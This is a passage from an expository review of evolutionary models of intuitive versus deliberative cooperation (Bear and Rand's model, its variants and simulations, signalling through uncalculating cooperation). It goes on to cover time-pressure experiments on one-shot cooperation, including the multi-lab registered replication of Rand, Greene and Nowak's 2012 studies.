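Suppose that *p* = 0.2, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, so that *p*(*b* − *c*) is 0.6. If everyone else has a threshold of 0.5, a player does best with 0.3. Once everyone has adopted 0.3, the best threshold is 0.18, and after that 0.108. Because each player does best by deliberating less than the others, thresholds fall toward zero, where nobody deliberates and everybody always defects. Bear and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

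The race goes downwards only if *p*(*b* − *c*) is less than *d*. Bear and colleagues assume this inequality in their equilibrium calculations to rule out a strategy that always deliberates. But in their example, with *d* = 1, it holds only for *p* below one third, and their graphs cover every value of *p* up to 1. At *p* = 0.5 the race goes upwards. The best reply to a partner with a threshold of 0.4 is a threshold of 0.6, the best reply to that is 0.9, and the next is the maximum of 1, at which everyone always deliberates.

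The conclusion still holds in the example, but for a different reason. If everyone always deliberates, everyone cooperates in every repeated game. A newcomer can then safely cooperate by intuition and deliberate only when the cost of deliberating is low. At *p* = 0.5, players who always deliberate earn 1.5 from repeated games and lose 0.5 to the cost of deliberation, for a net payoff of 1. Such a dual-process cooperator also earns 1.5 but loses 0.375, for a net payoff of 1.125, so its strategy spreads.

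Constant deliberation is an equilibrium only if *d* is at most the smaller of *p*(*b* − *c*) and *c*(1 − *p*). With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, some value of *p* meets this condition only if *d* is 0.75 or less. Bear and Rand discuss this case of low *d*. Players who always deliberate never act on impulse, so their deliberation does not correct a selfish impulse.

Both arguments depend on deliberation costs being uniformly distributed. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) examines other distributions, some of which allow dual-process defectors to succeed.

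### Evolution in simulated populations

An equilibrium calculation compares strategies two at a time and does not show whether a population with many strategies would reach the predicted one. Bear and Rand therefore also simulated evolution with virtual agents programmed in MATLAB, as Yale Scientific's *cooperating to understand cooperation* (2017) describes. Bear and colleagues describe the procedure for their own version in detail.

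The population has 50 agents. In each generation, one randomly chosen agent changes strategy. Occasionally it picks a new strategy at random, which represents a genetic mutation or a person trying something new. Otherwise it copies another agent, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The process can represent either genetic inheritance or social learning.

Selection in these calculations is strong. An agent's weight in the draw is *e*³ᵠ, where φ is its expected payoff. In a population divided equally between the two equilibrium strategies at *p* = 0.5, dual-process cooperators earn 0.875 on average and intuitive defectors 0.5, so a dual-process cooperator is about three times as likely to be copied as an intuitive defector.

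Bear and colleagues assume mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arises. The population therefore moves between states in which everyone plays the same strategy. For each pair of strategies, they calculate the probability that one strategy, starting with a single player, takes over a population playing the other. They then use these probabilities to calculate the share of time the population spends in each state.

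The method needs a finite list of strategies. *Code for Bear, Kagan, & Rand (2017)* (adambear91, 2017) allows each of the three responses to be either cooperation or defection, and the threshold to be any of 11 evenly spaced values from 0 to *d*. This makes 88 strategies when intuitive responses cannot depend on the type of game. Some are implausible, such as deliberating and then cooperating only in one-shot games, so the outcome does not depend on restricting the list to sensible strategies.

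The calculations closely match the predictions from risk dominance. Bear and colleagues repeated them with *b* from 2 to 8, *c* from 0.5 to 2 and *d* from 0.75 to 2, and the switch from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation occurred at the point given by the equation.

Mosleh and Rand obtained the same two strategies in populations of 100 agents, where each agent played only with its many neighbours. The responses that intuitive defectors would give after deliberating stayed near 50 per cent cooperation. Because these responses are never used, selection cannot act on them and they drift at random. The paper's introduction and results use *p* for the probability of a repeated game, but its methods paragraph uses it for the probability of a one-shot game. Only the first definition fits the finding that cooperation increases with *p*.

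The switch also occurs when agents learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, used the same games and payoffs, but each agent compared what it had earned from cooperating and from defecting in the latest round. It then raised or lowered its probability of cooperating by 0.1, and adjusted its deliberation threshold in the same way. In 5 per cent of cases it moved in the wrong direction.

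As *p* rose from 0 to 1, average intuitive cooperation increased from about 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Agents were also willing to pay about twice as much to deliberate as in Mosleh and Rand's simulations. Mastrandrea and colleagues give good evidence that the two favoured strategies do not depend on one particular evolutionary process, although the amount of deliberation does. Their study is less informative about the effects of the payoffs and the distribution of costs, which they did not change.

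### The objection that the model leaves out altruism

In their letter *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that everyone who survives in Bear and Rand's model is ultimately self-interested. Players cooperate in one-shot games only as a spillover from games in which cooperating benefits them. Myrseth and Wollbrant argue that many people help others for its own sake. They cite strong reciprocity, the tendency to reward cooperation and punish violations of norms even when doing so leaves one worse off, and the emotional satisfaction people get from giving. They also mention a study in which brain areas that process rewards were more active when people gave to charity voluntarily.

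Myrseth and Wollbrant consider a player who would still cooperate after learning that the game is one-shot. In a repeated game, an altruist and a selfish player both want to cooperate. In a one-shot game, only the altruist gives up *c*, so the altruist leaves fewer descendants. They conclude that altruistic preferences would die out, and that selfish players could invade a population of altruists.

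In the model, altruists are vulnerable to players who cooperate by default but sometimes deliberate and defect in one-shot games, and much less vulnerable to players who always defect. An altruist has no reason to deliberate, because they would cooperate in both games, so they behave as an intuitive cooperator. At *p* = 0.5, with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, a population of altruists earns 3 each. A dual-process cooperator who joins them earns 3.125, because they save an average of 0.25 by defecting in half of the one-shot games and pay an average of 0.125 to deliberate. An intuitive defector who joins them earns 2, because nobody keeps cooperating with a defector in the repeated games.

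The altruist's disadvantage is often small. An altruist earns *T*²/(2*d*) less than a dual-process cooperator, which is 0.125 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.005 at *p* = 0.9. Where most encounters have future consequences, selection against altruists would be weak, and a modest advantage from outside the model could outweigh it. Bear and colleagues acknowledge that altruists might gain such an advantage if others favoured partners who cooperate without calculating. Players in the model cannot do this because they cannot see whether a partner stopped to think.

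A defender of the model can also reply that it describes what players do, not what they feel. A dual-process cooperator who acts on intuition in a one-shot game gives up *c* for a stranger and gets nothing back. The impulse behind that choice could well be sympathy or the pleasure of giving, even though selection favoured it because it usually benefits the player. Bear and colleagues make a similar distinction between the psychological process that leads to a choice and the reason that process evolved, though not in answer to the letter.

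This reply works for impulsive generosity but not for generosity that persists after reflection. In the model, nobody who deliberates and recognizes a one-shot game cooperates. If many people do cooperate in that situation, the model is at best incomplete, and its prediction about deliberation could also be wrong. A person who cares enough about the partner has no reason to switch to defection after thinking, and someone who defects on impulse might even switch to cooperation, as in the self-control account.

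Myrseth and Wollbrant go further and say that the model is unsuitable for deciding whether cooperation is intuitive. That seems too strong, because the model shows that selfish competition alone can produce a cooperative impulse, a useful result whether or not people also have altruistic motives. But it cannot show that human cooperation arose this way, because it excludes the main alternative from the start.

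## What happens when the evolutionary model's assumptions change

Besides leaving out altruism, Bear and Rand's model assumes that every deliberation cost up to the maximum is equally likely, that players who deliberate never err, that players cannot tell one game from another by intuition, that they meet at random, and that they cannot see whether a partner stopped to think. Theorists, including Bear and Rand, have changed each of these assumptions. Some changes allow a selfish impulse to evolve alongside deliberation, while others mainly affect how much players deliberate.

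### Deliberation costs that cluster around a typical value

In a population of dual-process defectors, who cooperate only after discovering that a game is repeated, deliberating pays only if the partner deliberates too. Let F(*T*) be the probability that the deliberation cost is *T* or less. A partner with threshold *T* then deliberates with probability F(*T*), so a player gains *p*(*b* − *c*)F(*T*) on average by deliberating. In equilibrium, this gain equals the threshold that everyone uses:

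*T* = *p*(*b* − *c*)F(*T*).

With a uniform distribution, F(*T*) is *T*/*d*, and both sides of the equation are straight lines through the origin. As explained earlier, thresholds then either fall to zero or rise until everyone always deliberates, so no population settles on deliberating some of the time to correct a selfish impulse.

Jagau and van Veelen (2016), summarising the work behind *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, find that selection can favour dual-process defectors if the distribution of costs is hump-shaped, like the normal distribution. Most costs then lie near a typical value, so F(*T*) starts almost flat, rises steeply around that value and levels off. Such a curve can cross the straight line at a point where the curve is flatter than the line. If thresholds drift slightly from that point, the best reply brings them back.

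Suppose *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, so *p*(*b* − *c*) is 0.6. The deliberation cost is very close to 0.3 in 90 per cent of encounters and close to 1 in the rest.

| Threshold everyone else uses | Chance that the partner deliberates | Best threshold in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 0.54 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.54 |

Thresholds that start clearly above 0.3 settle at 0.54, and those that start below 0.3 fall to zero. At a threshold of 0.54, players deliberate whenever the cost is near 0.3, which happens in nine-tenths of encounters, and act on intuition in the rest.

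Defection must also be the better impulse in that remaining tenth. Cooperating would gain 3 if the game is repeated and the partner has deliberated, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.54. It would lose 1 if the game is one-shot, for an expected loss of 0.8. Defection is therefore the better impulse, as it is whenever *T* is below *c*(1 − *p*), the threshold of a dual-process cooperator.

With these costs, dual-process defection is an equilibrium when *p* is between about 0.11 and 0.27. Below that range, the gain from deliberating is less than 0.3, and above it a player does better by cooperating intuitively. Dual-process cooperation requires *p* to exceed 0.25 whatever the distribution, so the two strategies are equilibria in mostly different environments.

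Selection does not necessarily favour dual-process defection, even when it is an equilibrium. Intuitive defection is also an equilibrium here, and a dual-process defector who meets an intuitive defector bears the cost of deliberation without gaining anything. In the example, dual-process defectors outperform intuitive defectors only once they make up 56 per cent of the population. If the typical cost of deliberation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the share needed falls to 37 per cent, and dual-process defection becomes risk-dominant. How common dual-process defectors should be therefore depends on the typical cost of deliberation, and choosing a distribution for the model does not establish what that cost is.

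The result overturns Bear and Rand's claim that selection never favours a selfish impulse that deliberation corrects. It gives less support to the self-control account, because dual-process defectors still defect when they discover that the game is one-shot. Deliberation makes them more cooperative only when cooperating is in their interest.

Jagau and van Veelen also let players choose a move in each round instead of committing to tit-for-tat or always defect at the start. They find "waiting" equilibria, in which players wait to see whether another round follows rather than deliberating about whether the game is repeated. For example, two players could defect in the first round and cooperate from the second onwards. In an endless game, one lost round does not affect their average payoff. In a ten-round game, they lose a tenth of what they could have earned and may do better by deliberating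 early.

### Deliberation that errs and intuition that notices

People can deliberate carefully and still be wrong about a situation, because they often cannot know whether they will meet someone again. Bear and colleagues give deliberation an accuracy, *y*, between 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) and 1. A dual-process cooperator then saves *c* in only a share *y* of one-shot games. In repeated games, the player sometimes mistakes the game for a one-shot one, defects, and loses *b* − *c* if the partner cooperates. Setting the threshold equal to the expected benefit of deliberating gives

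*T* = *c*(1 − *p*)*y* − *p*(*b* − *c*)(1 − *y*)[1 − (*T*/*d*)(1 − *y*)],

where the square bracket is the chance that the partner does not make the same mistake.

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 if deliberation is perfect and 0.30 if it is 90 per cent accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected benefit of deliberating is no longer positive once *p* reaches 0.75, so the player stops deliberating and always cooperates intuitively. An error rate of one in ten is enough to do this because a mistaken defection in a repeated game loses three times as much payoff as a mistaken act of cooperation in a one-shot game.

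Errors also make the benefit *b* matter. At *p* = 0.5 and 90 per cent accuracy, doubling *b* from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10, because the player has more to lose by defecting against a long-term partner. Cooperation in one-shot games rises from 73 to 91 per cent. Bear and colleagues note that this increase fits experimental evidence that people cooperate more when cooperation does more good, a pattern that the model with perfect deliberation cannot explain.

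They then let intuition pick up cues, so that it identifies the game correctly with a probability above one half. When intuition is accurate enough, a new equilibrium appears, the dual-process attender. This player cooperates by intuition if the game seems to be repeated and defects if it seems to be one-shot, and deliberates to correct mistakes in either direction. The table compares the strategies, assuming that deliberation is perfect and that the attender's intuition is right 75 per cent of the time:

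| Strategy | One-shot games, by intuition | Repeated games, by intuition | One-shot games, after deliberating | Repeated games, after deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive defector | 0% | 0% | never deliberates | never deliberates |
| Intuitive cooperator | 100% | 100% | never deliberates | never deliberates |
| Dual-process cooperator | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Dual-process defector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
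| Dual-process attender | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

*Share of games in which each player cooperates.*

Deliberation makes attenders less cooperative in one-shot games and more cooperative in repeated ones. It does not increase cooperation in one-shot games in any of the five cases. If an experiment found that people became more generous to anonymous strangers after reflection, that would count against this whole family of models, not only the version with a cooperative impulse.

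As *p* rises, the attender also becomes more willing to deliberate, while the dual-process cooperator becomes less willing. If intuition is right 75 per cent of the time, the attender's threshold rises from 0.32 at *p* = 0.2 to 0.41 at *p* = 0.4, because mistakes in repeated games, which lose more payoff, become more common. The dual-process cooperator's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over the same range.

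Better intuition can thus lead a population to deliberate more. Intuitive defectors don't deliberate because a partner cooperates only after deliberating too. Once players can intuitively recognize some repeated games, a partner may cooperate without deliberating, so it becomes worthwhile to check whether the game is repeated.

At high values of *p*, selection still favours dual-process cooperators, who ignore the cues and cooperate whenever they act on intuition. Bear and colleagues conclude that inflexible intuitions may be an adaptation rather than a cognitive limit. A person might be able to sense that they will never meet a stranger again and still do better by intuitively cooperating with everyone.

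Attenders probably resemble people in daily life more than people in a laboratory. Accent, dress and skin colour can trigger an intuitive judgment about who is likely to reciprocate. Deliberation could then make a person more cooperative towards an outsider they had wrongly judged unlikely to reciprocate. Anonymous players at computer terminals have few such cues, so Bear and colleagues expect them to behave like dual-process cooperators, who make the same choice in repeated games whether or not they deliberate.

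### Who meets whom, and how players learn

Random matching is unrealistic because people mostly deal with neighbours, colleagues and friends. Mosleh and Rand arranged their simulated agents in a ring. Each agent played with the same number of neighbours on either side and copied successful neighbours. When agents had fewer neighbours, intuitive cooperation took over at lower values of *p*, and dual-process cooperators deliberated less.

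Copying neighbours creates clusters of agents who use the same strategy, so a cooperator meets cooperators more often than chance would suggest. Clustering also reduces what deliberation can gain. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with an extra probability *a*. An agent that deliberates more often saves *c* in more one-shot games, but its own type also deliberates more often and withholds the benefit *b* from it. The best threshold becomes

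*T* = (1 − *p*)(*c* − *ab*).

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, an extra probability of 0.1 reduces the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. At 0.25, deliberating no longer has any benefit. In Mosleh and Rand's simulations, agents with fewer than *b*/*c* neighbours (here, four) cooperated at every value of *p*.

Mosleh and Rand found almost the same pattern in networks with shortcuts between distant agents, networks with a few highly connected agents, and random networks. The number of neighbours each agent has therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the network.

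The effect of having few neighbours depends on how agents learn. Mosleh and Rand found high rates of intuitive cooperation in sparse networks, even when one-shot games were common. But when Mastrandrea and colleagues modelled agents that learn from their own payoffs and don't copy others, fewer neighbours made dual-process cooperation harder to establish. Agents with only two neighbours did not become mostly cooperative by intuition until *p* exceeded 0.5. When one-shot games were common, intuitive cooperation stayed near 10 per cent for any number of neighbours.

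Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason to future research, but their learning rule suggests two possible reasons. Agents who do not copy their neighbours cannot form clusters of similar strategies. They also adjust a response only after seeing what both cooperation and defection earned in the same round, and an agent who plays two games per round often tries only cooperation or only defection. The finding that sparse networks favour cooperative impulses therefore applies to habits that people pick up from those around them, and not necessarily to habits they form through trial and error.

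People may also be more likely to meet others who are thinking the same way they are. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2022), in *Assortativity in cognition*, point out that this could happen because both people in an encounter often face the same circumstances, such as a shortage of time, or because people who tend to deliberate may seek each other's company.

In their simulations, 500 agents played in random pairs over 5,000 periods. Each agent remembered the average past reward for cooperating and for defecting, weighted toward recent rewards. An agent acting on intuition chose the action with the higher remembered reward, while one who deliberated recognized the game and chose the best action for it. With probability *A*, both partners had to use the same mode of thinking. The proportion of intuitive decisions was fixed, so the model explains which action people learn to choose intuitively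 but not how much they deliberate.

Intuitive cooperation rose steadily with *A*, and the payoffs may explain why. Bilancini and colleagues add 1 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, so two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When two deliberating agents meet, they both cooperate in a repeated game and both defect in a one-shot game, so they remember that cooperation earned 4 and defection earned 1. But a deliberating agent who defects against an intuitive cooperator earns 5 and remembers defection as highly rewarding. The more often deliberating agents meet each other, the fewer such memories they form.

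For the same reason, agents who deliberated more often had more cooperative intuitions. Assortment mattered most when agents seldom deliberated and repeated games were rare. Under those conditions, intuition was often less cooperative than deliberation at low values of *A* and more cooperative at high ones.

Bilancini and colleagues warn that such assortment may not always be good for people. They also simulated pairs of one-shot dilemmas in which the selfish action in one game was the generous action in the other. An agent who fails to recognize the game may then be generous by mistake, which raises total payoffs, so the effect of assortment on welfare has to be worked out case by case.

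### When other people can see the thinking

In all of these models, players deliberate in private. If partners can see whether a player deliberates, the player may have a reason not to, even when deliberating would cost nothing. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) studies this with the envelope game. In each round, player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. Player 1 may open it before deciding whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees whether player 1 looked and whether player 1 cooperated, then continues or ends the relationship.

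For example, let cooperation earn player 1 a payoff of 1 per round, and let each round be followed by another with a probability of 0.8, so that a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Defecting earns 2 in four rounds out of five and 10 in the fifth, an average of 3.6. Player 2 gains 1 from each act of cooperation and loses 5 from each defection. Player 1's total expected payoffs are:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves if player 1 looks | Player 2 leaves only if player 1 defects |
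|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, and always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Always defect | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If player 2 tolerates looking, player 1 does best to look and defect only when the temptation is large. Player 2 then gains 1 in four rounds out of five on average and loses 5 in the other, an average loss of 0.2 per round, so player 2 would do better to leave. If player 2 leaves whenever player 1 looks, player 1 does best to cooperate without looking.

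Hoffman and colleagues show that cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if the value of the relationship is at least the *average* temptation, here 3.6. Someone who looks and always cooperates has to resist the *largest* temptation, so that strategy is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth at least 10. Between these values, people can cooperate only if they don't look. This is an example of strategic ignorance, in which a player gains because others know they lack information that would be useful to have in private.

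Looking does no harm by itself, so player 2 has no immediate reason to care about it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that player 1 looks, player 2 does better by paying attention to whether it happens. They also simulated two evolving populations, one for each role, from 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of player 1's payoff from cooperation. Cooperation without looking emerged where the equilibrium conditions allow it, although some populations ended up with everyone defecting.

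Not looking at the payoffs can build trust even when the players do not interact repeatedly. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015), player 1 decides whether to look at the payoffs, and player 2 then decides whether to leave or to let player 1 choose. A player 1 who has not looked can respond only to the average payoff from cooperating, so player 2 may trust that player when it would be unwise to trust one who knows the actual payoffs.

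The social heuristics hypothesis explains intuitive cooperation by the mental effort it saves. Hoffman and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a fast decision can show others that a person has not weighed the costs of cooperating. They argue that others can detect this because people who deliberate take longer and sometimes blush or stammer. In one variant of the game, players can look to see how likely the relationship is to continue. People who never look would then cooperate even in one-shot encounters, and others could count on them.

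The two explanations make different predictions. If people cooperate intuitively only to save effort, decisions about cooperation should be no more automatic than other decisions that usually have the same answer, and being observed should make no difference. Hoffman and colleagues predict that these decisions will be more automatic than others, and that people will have more trust in those who cooperate without hesitating. They cite an experiment in which readers judged people more favourably if they returned a lost wallet immediately than if they hesitated first.

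*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* reports two experiments in which participants decided whether to help at a cost to themselves. In the first, they could choose whether to find out the exact cost beforehand. In the second, the experimenters measured how long they deliberated. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who cooperated this way seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy.

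FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications of published studies, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. The evidence that people use uncalculating cooperation as a signal is now mixed, though one failed replication does not show that people ignore how others decide. The logic of the envelope game does not depend on this evidence.

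*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* also includes strategic ignorance among the ways evolved players can use intuition. Jagau and van Veelen obtained it by letting players in their version of Bear and Rand's model see whether a partner deliberates. This bears on the earlier objection about altruism, because in such a population people who cooperate without checking the game can gain others' trust and so earn more than people who check.

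Observers can favour inflexible behaviour even when they cannot observe deliberation. In the signalling model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, patient people are more likely both to contribute to a shared project and to repay trust later, so others use contributions to decide whom to trust. Someone who fails to contribute may have a good excuse, but the circumstances are ambiguous, so observers must choose between a flexible rule that accepts excuses and a rigid one that does not. The benefit a contribution creates does not affect the equilibrium conditions, so people could come to demand burdensome displays of loyalty that help nobody.

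Models published in 2025 and 2026 study a costless, non-binding signal, an announcement that one intends to cooperate. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), each player first announces or stays silent and then plays a one-shot dilemma, in which their choice may depend on the other player's announcement. Players who use such a conditional strategy incur a reasoning cost, γ, while unconditional cooperators and defectors do not. Conditional players have no disadvantage from this cost if γ is zero, but only the unconditional strategies remain viable if it is high. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) applies the same kind of cost to conditional players and also to players who stay silent and then cooperate with everyone, since their silence does not match their behaviour. The cost is attached to the strategy, as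 a complexity cost is, so players cannot decide in each encounter whether to incur it.

*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) finds that announcements alone cannot sustain cooperation when players meet at random. On networks they can, and cooperation is highest at intermediate values of γ. The payoffs could produce cycles. Conditional cooperators, who announce and then cooperate only with others who announce, can resist silent defectors. Unconditional cooperators earn the same among them without incurring γ and can replace them, after which silent defectors can exploit the unconditional cooperators. The cycle can restart only if conditional cooperators meet each other often enough to make up for γ, which is easier in a cluster of neighbours than in a large mixed population. Deliberation can support cooperation in this one-shot game because players can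 respond to their partner's announcement, which Bear and Rand's players do not have.

### When deliberation changes the environment

Bear and Rand's model assumes that the mix of games and the cost of deliberation stay the same however much players deliberate. Two models from 2015 drop this assumption, but they are about foraging and saving, so they address how common deliberation becomes, not whether it makes people more cooperative.

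In *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015) compare two types of agent that look for food. Intuitive agents act quickly, so they find food more often, but they eat it all at once. Deliberating agents spread each item evenly over the time until they expect to find another. Eating a portion *z* of an item adds *z*/(*a* + *z*) to an agent's fitness, and large meals are wasteful when *a* is small. If *a* is 0.15, a whole item eaten at once adds 0.87, while the same item eaten in five equal portions adds 2.86.

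Let *x* be the share of deliberating agents, ρ the basic chance of finding an item in each period, and β the advantage that speed gives intuitive agents. An intuitive agent finds food with probability ρ(1 + β*x*), and a deliberating agent with probability ρ(1 − β(1 − *x*)). With *a* = 0.15 and β = 0.5, their average fitness per period is:

| Environment | Population | Intuitive agent | Deliberating agent |
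|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce food (ρ = 0.2) | Almost all intuitive | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Scarce food (ρ = 0.2) | Almost all deliberating | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Plentiful food (ρ = 0.65) | Almost all intuitive | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food (ρ = 0.65) | Almost all deliberating | 0.85 | 0.81 |

When food is scarce, deliberating agents do better whichever type is more common, so they take over. When it is plentiful, each type does better while it is rare, so the two coexist. If speed gives a large advantage, each type can do better while it is common, as happens at β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3. Which type takes over then depends on the starting population.

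Toupo and colleagues then let β rise with the share of deliberating agents. They reason that careful planners support a denser population, in which more agents compete for each item and speed matters more. Deliberating agents can therefore lose their advantage as they spread, and the population may cycle between the two types indefinitely. With *a* = 0.8, these cycles occur when ρ lies between about 0.1 and 0.52, but only if β adjusts slowly enough. If it adjusts quickly, the population settles at a stable mixture. They also find cycles when deliberating agents make food more plentiful for everyone, again only with a long delay.

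In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) obtained similar dynamics with agents that, like real people, use both kinds of thinking. Each agent had an inherited probability of overriding its impulse to eat everything at once. An agent that deliberated could store food for later, but it lost any food it competed for with an agent acting on impulse. Every population began with no deliberation.

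When a successful population could grow easily, deliberation first spread in small populations and then declined as growing numbers made competition more frequent. When growth was difficult, small populations died out before evolving enough deliberation to survive, while larger ones lasted long enough to evolve it. In other simulations, well-fed agents that deliberated made the environment richer. Food became so plentiful that saving it was hardly worthwhile, so impulsive agents spread and the environment deteriorated until deliberation became advantageous again. These cycles appeared only when the environment started out neither very poor nor very rich.

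Deliberation still rises and falls when the model's impulsive agents are made less rigid, and arguably more realistic. Tomlin and colleagues tested this by letting the automatic rule for eating evolve, since natural selection could improve it, and by giving impulsive agents access to stored food. The pattern persisted because agents that deliberate adjust within a lifetime, while an inherited rule changes only over generations. The model's treatment of deliberation is less realistic. Agents that deliberate calculate an optimal plan, which Tomlin and colleagues concede is almost certainly beyond any real creature, so the model probably overstates the benefit of deliberating.

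## Time-pressure experiments in one-shot cooperation games

A dual-process cooperator cooperates more in one-shot games when it has little chance to deliberate, while the self-control account implies that hurried people cooperate less. Psychologists and economists have mostly tested these predictions by telling some participants to answer within a few seconds (time pressure) and others to wait at least that long before answering (time delay). Researchers randomly assign these instructions, so the two groups should be alike on average, and any reliable difference in cooperation must come from the instructions. Attributing that difference to intuition also requires assuming that hurried people deliberate less.

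### The 2012 studies and the first replications

Rand, Greene and Nowak varied decision time in two of the ten studies in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). They recruited people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, for study 6 and brought college students into a laboratory for study 7. Participants read about a one-shot, four-player public goods game with a multiplier of two, then decided on the next screen how much to give. Half had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 10 seconds.

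In studies 6 and 7 of *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* (Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues, 2017), people under time pressure gave more than those under time delay. In study 7 the difference was 15.31 percentage points, as a share of the money each player received. But this comparison covered only participants who obeyed their time limit, and many did not. Under time pressure, 48 per cent of people in study 6 and 46 per cent in study 7 took too long. Under time delay, 19 and 10 per cent answered too soon.

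Rand, Greene and Nowak's comparison is a compliant-only analysis, which excludes participants who disobeyed the time constraint. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group. They calculated that the students in study 7 gave 49.4 per cent under pressure and 40.8 per cent under delay. The 8.6-point difference had a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so study 7 alone could not rule out that the time limit had no effect.

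Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, argued that the exclusions had created the original result. None of their five experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, confirmed it. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013), in *Rand et al. reply*, reanalysed studies 6 and 7 and maintained that the effect was real. When they combined the two studies and excluded no one, people under time pressure gave 6.0 points more (interval 1.1 to 10.9), as reported in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (Rand, 2017).

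The 2013 reply also cited a pooled analysis of 15 time-limit studies with 6,910 decisions, which Rand and co-workers published in 2014. Rand reports that time pressure increased cooperation whether or not the analysis included people who disobeyed the time limit. The pool contained every such study that Rand's laboratory had run, published or not, so selective publication cannot explain the result. However, the result does not show that other researchers would find the same effect. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) note that a later meta-analysis included 12 time-limit studies of social dilemmas by unaffiliated groups, none of which found a positive effect.

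Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, ran five experiments on Mechanical Turk, in which each player could give up to 40 cents. They explained the payoff rule in more detail than the 2012 instructions had, found no reliable effect, and wondered whether the explanation had made everyone reflective. They then changed their procedure step by step until it matched study 6. The table shows average contributions, in cents, among participants who obeyed the time limits:

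| Experiment | Time pressure | Time delay | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: detailed instructions, human partners | 20.8 | 17.1 | +9 |
| 2a: original instructions, participants type an amount | 23.1 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 2b: as 2a, but participants move a slider | 22.7 | 24.6 | −5 |
| 2c: as 2b, but participants time their own delay | 24.7 | 22.3 | +6 |

*Experiment 1 also had conditions with computer partners and with known contributions; the row shows the one closest to study 6.*

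None of these differences was statistically significant. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester then tested inexperienced participants, because US Mechanical Turk workers reported having played a median of ten public goods games, which could have changed their habits. They found no effect in this group either.

In the first experiment, only three people missed the time limit and hurried participants took about four seconds on average, so slow answers were not much of a problem. But the groups in the table were too small, with 33 to 59 people each. Chance alone can easily produce differences of the size shown, and one experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect, so a much larger sample was necessary.

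### The registered replication

The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* organised a registered replication of study 7. In this format, many laboratories follow the same protocol, settled in advance, and the journal publishes every completed study whatever its result. Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen wrote the protocol, and Rand supplied the original materials and vetted the plan. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries collected usable data from 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, most of them students.

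Each player received $4, or an amount with similar purchasing power. Software assigned people to conditions, so the experimenters in the room did not know who was under pressure. At Rand's suggestion, the laboratories added timers to the decision screen. One counted down from 10 seconds for people under pressure, and the other counted up for those who had to wait.

In the intention-to-treat analysis, which Bouwmeester and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main one, people under time pressure gave 0.37 points *less* than people under delay (interval −2.60 to 1.86). The differences in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

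Only 34.1 per cent of the people under pressure answered in time, so 65.9 per cent missed the limit, compared with 7.5 per cent who answered too soon under delay. The protocol called for a compliant-only analysis if more than a tenth of participants disobeyed. That analysis put the difference at 10.37 points, somewhat less than the original 15.31:

| Participants in the analysis | Number | Pressure minus delay, in percentage points |
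|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only people new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only people who understood the payoffs | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only people who obeyed the time limit | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Only people who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

Experience with similar studies does not explain the null result, because the difference was also slightly negative among participants new to such studies. A lack of trust does not explain it either, since laboratories whose participants reported more trust did not find a larger effect. A difference appears only when the analysis excludes people who disobeyed the time limit.

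### How slow answers can create a false effect

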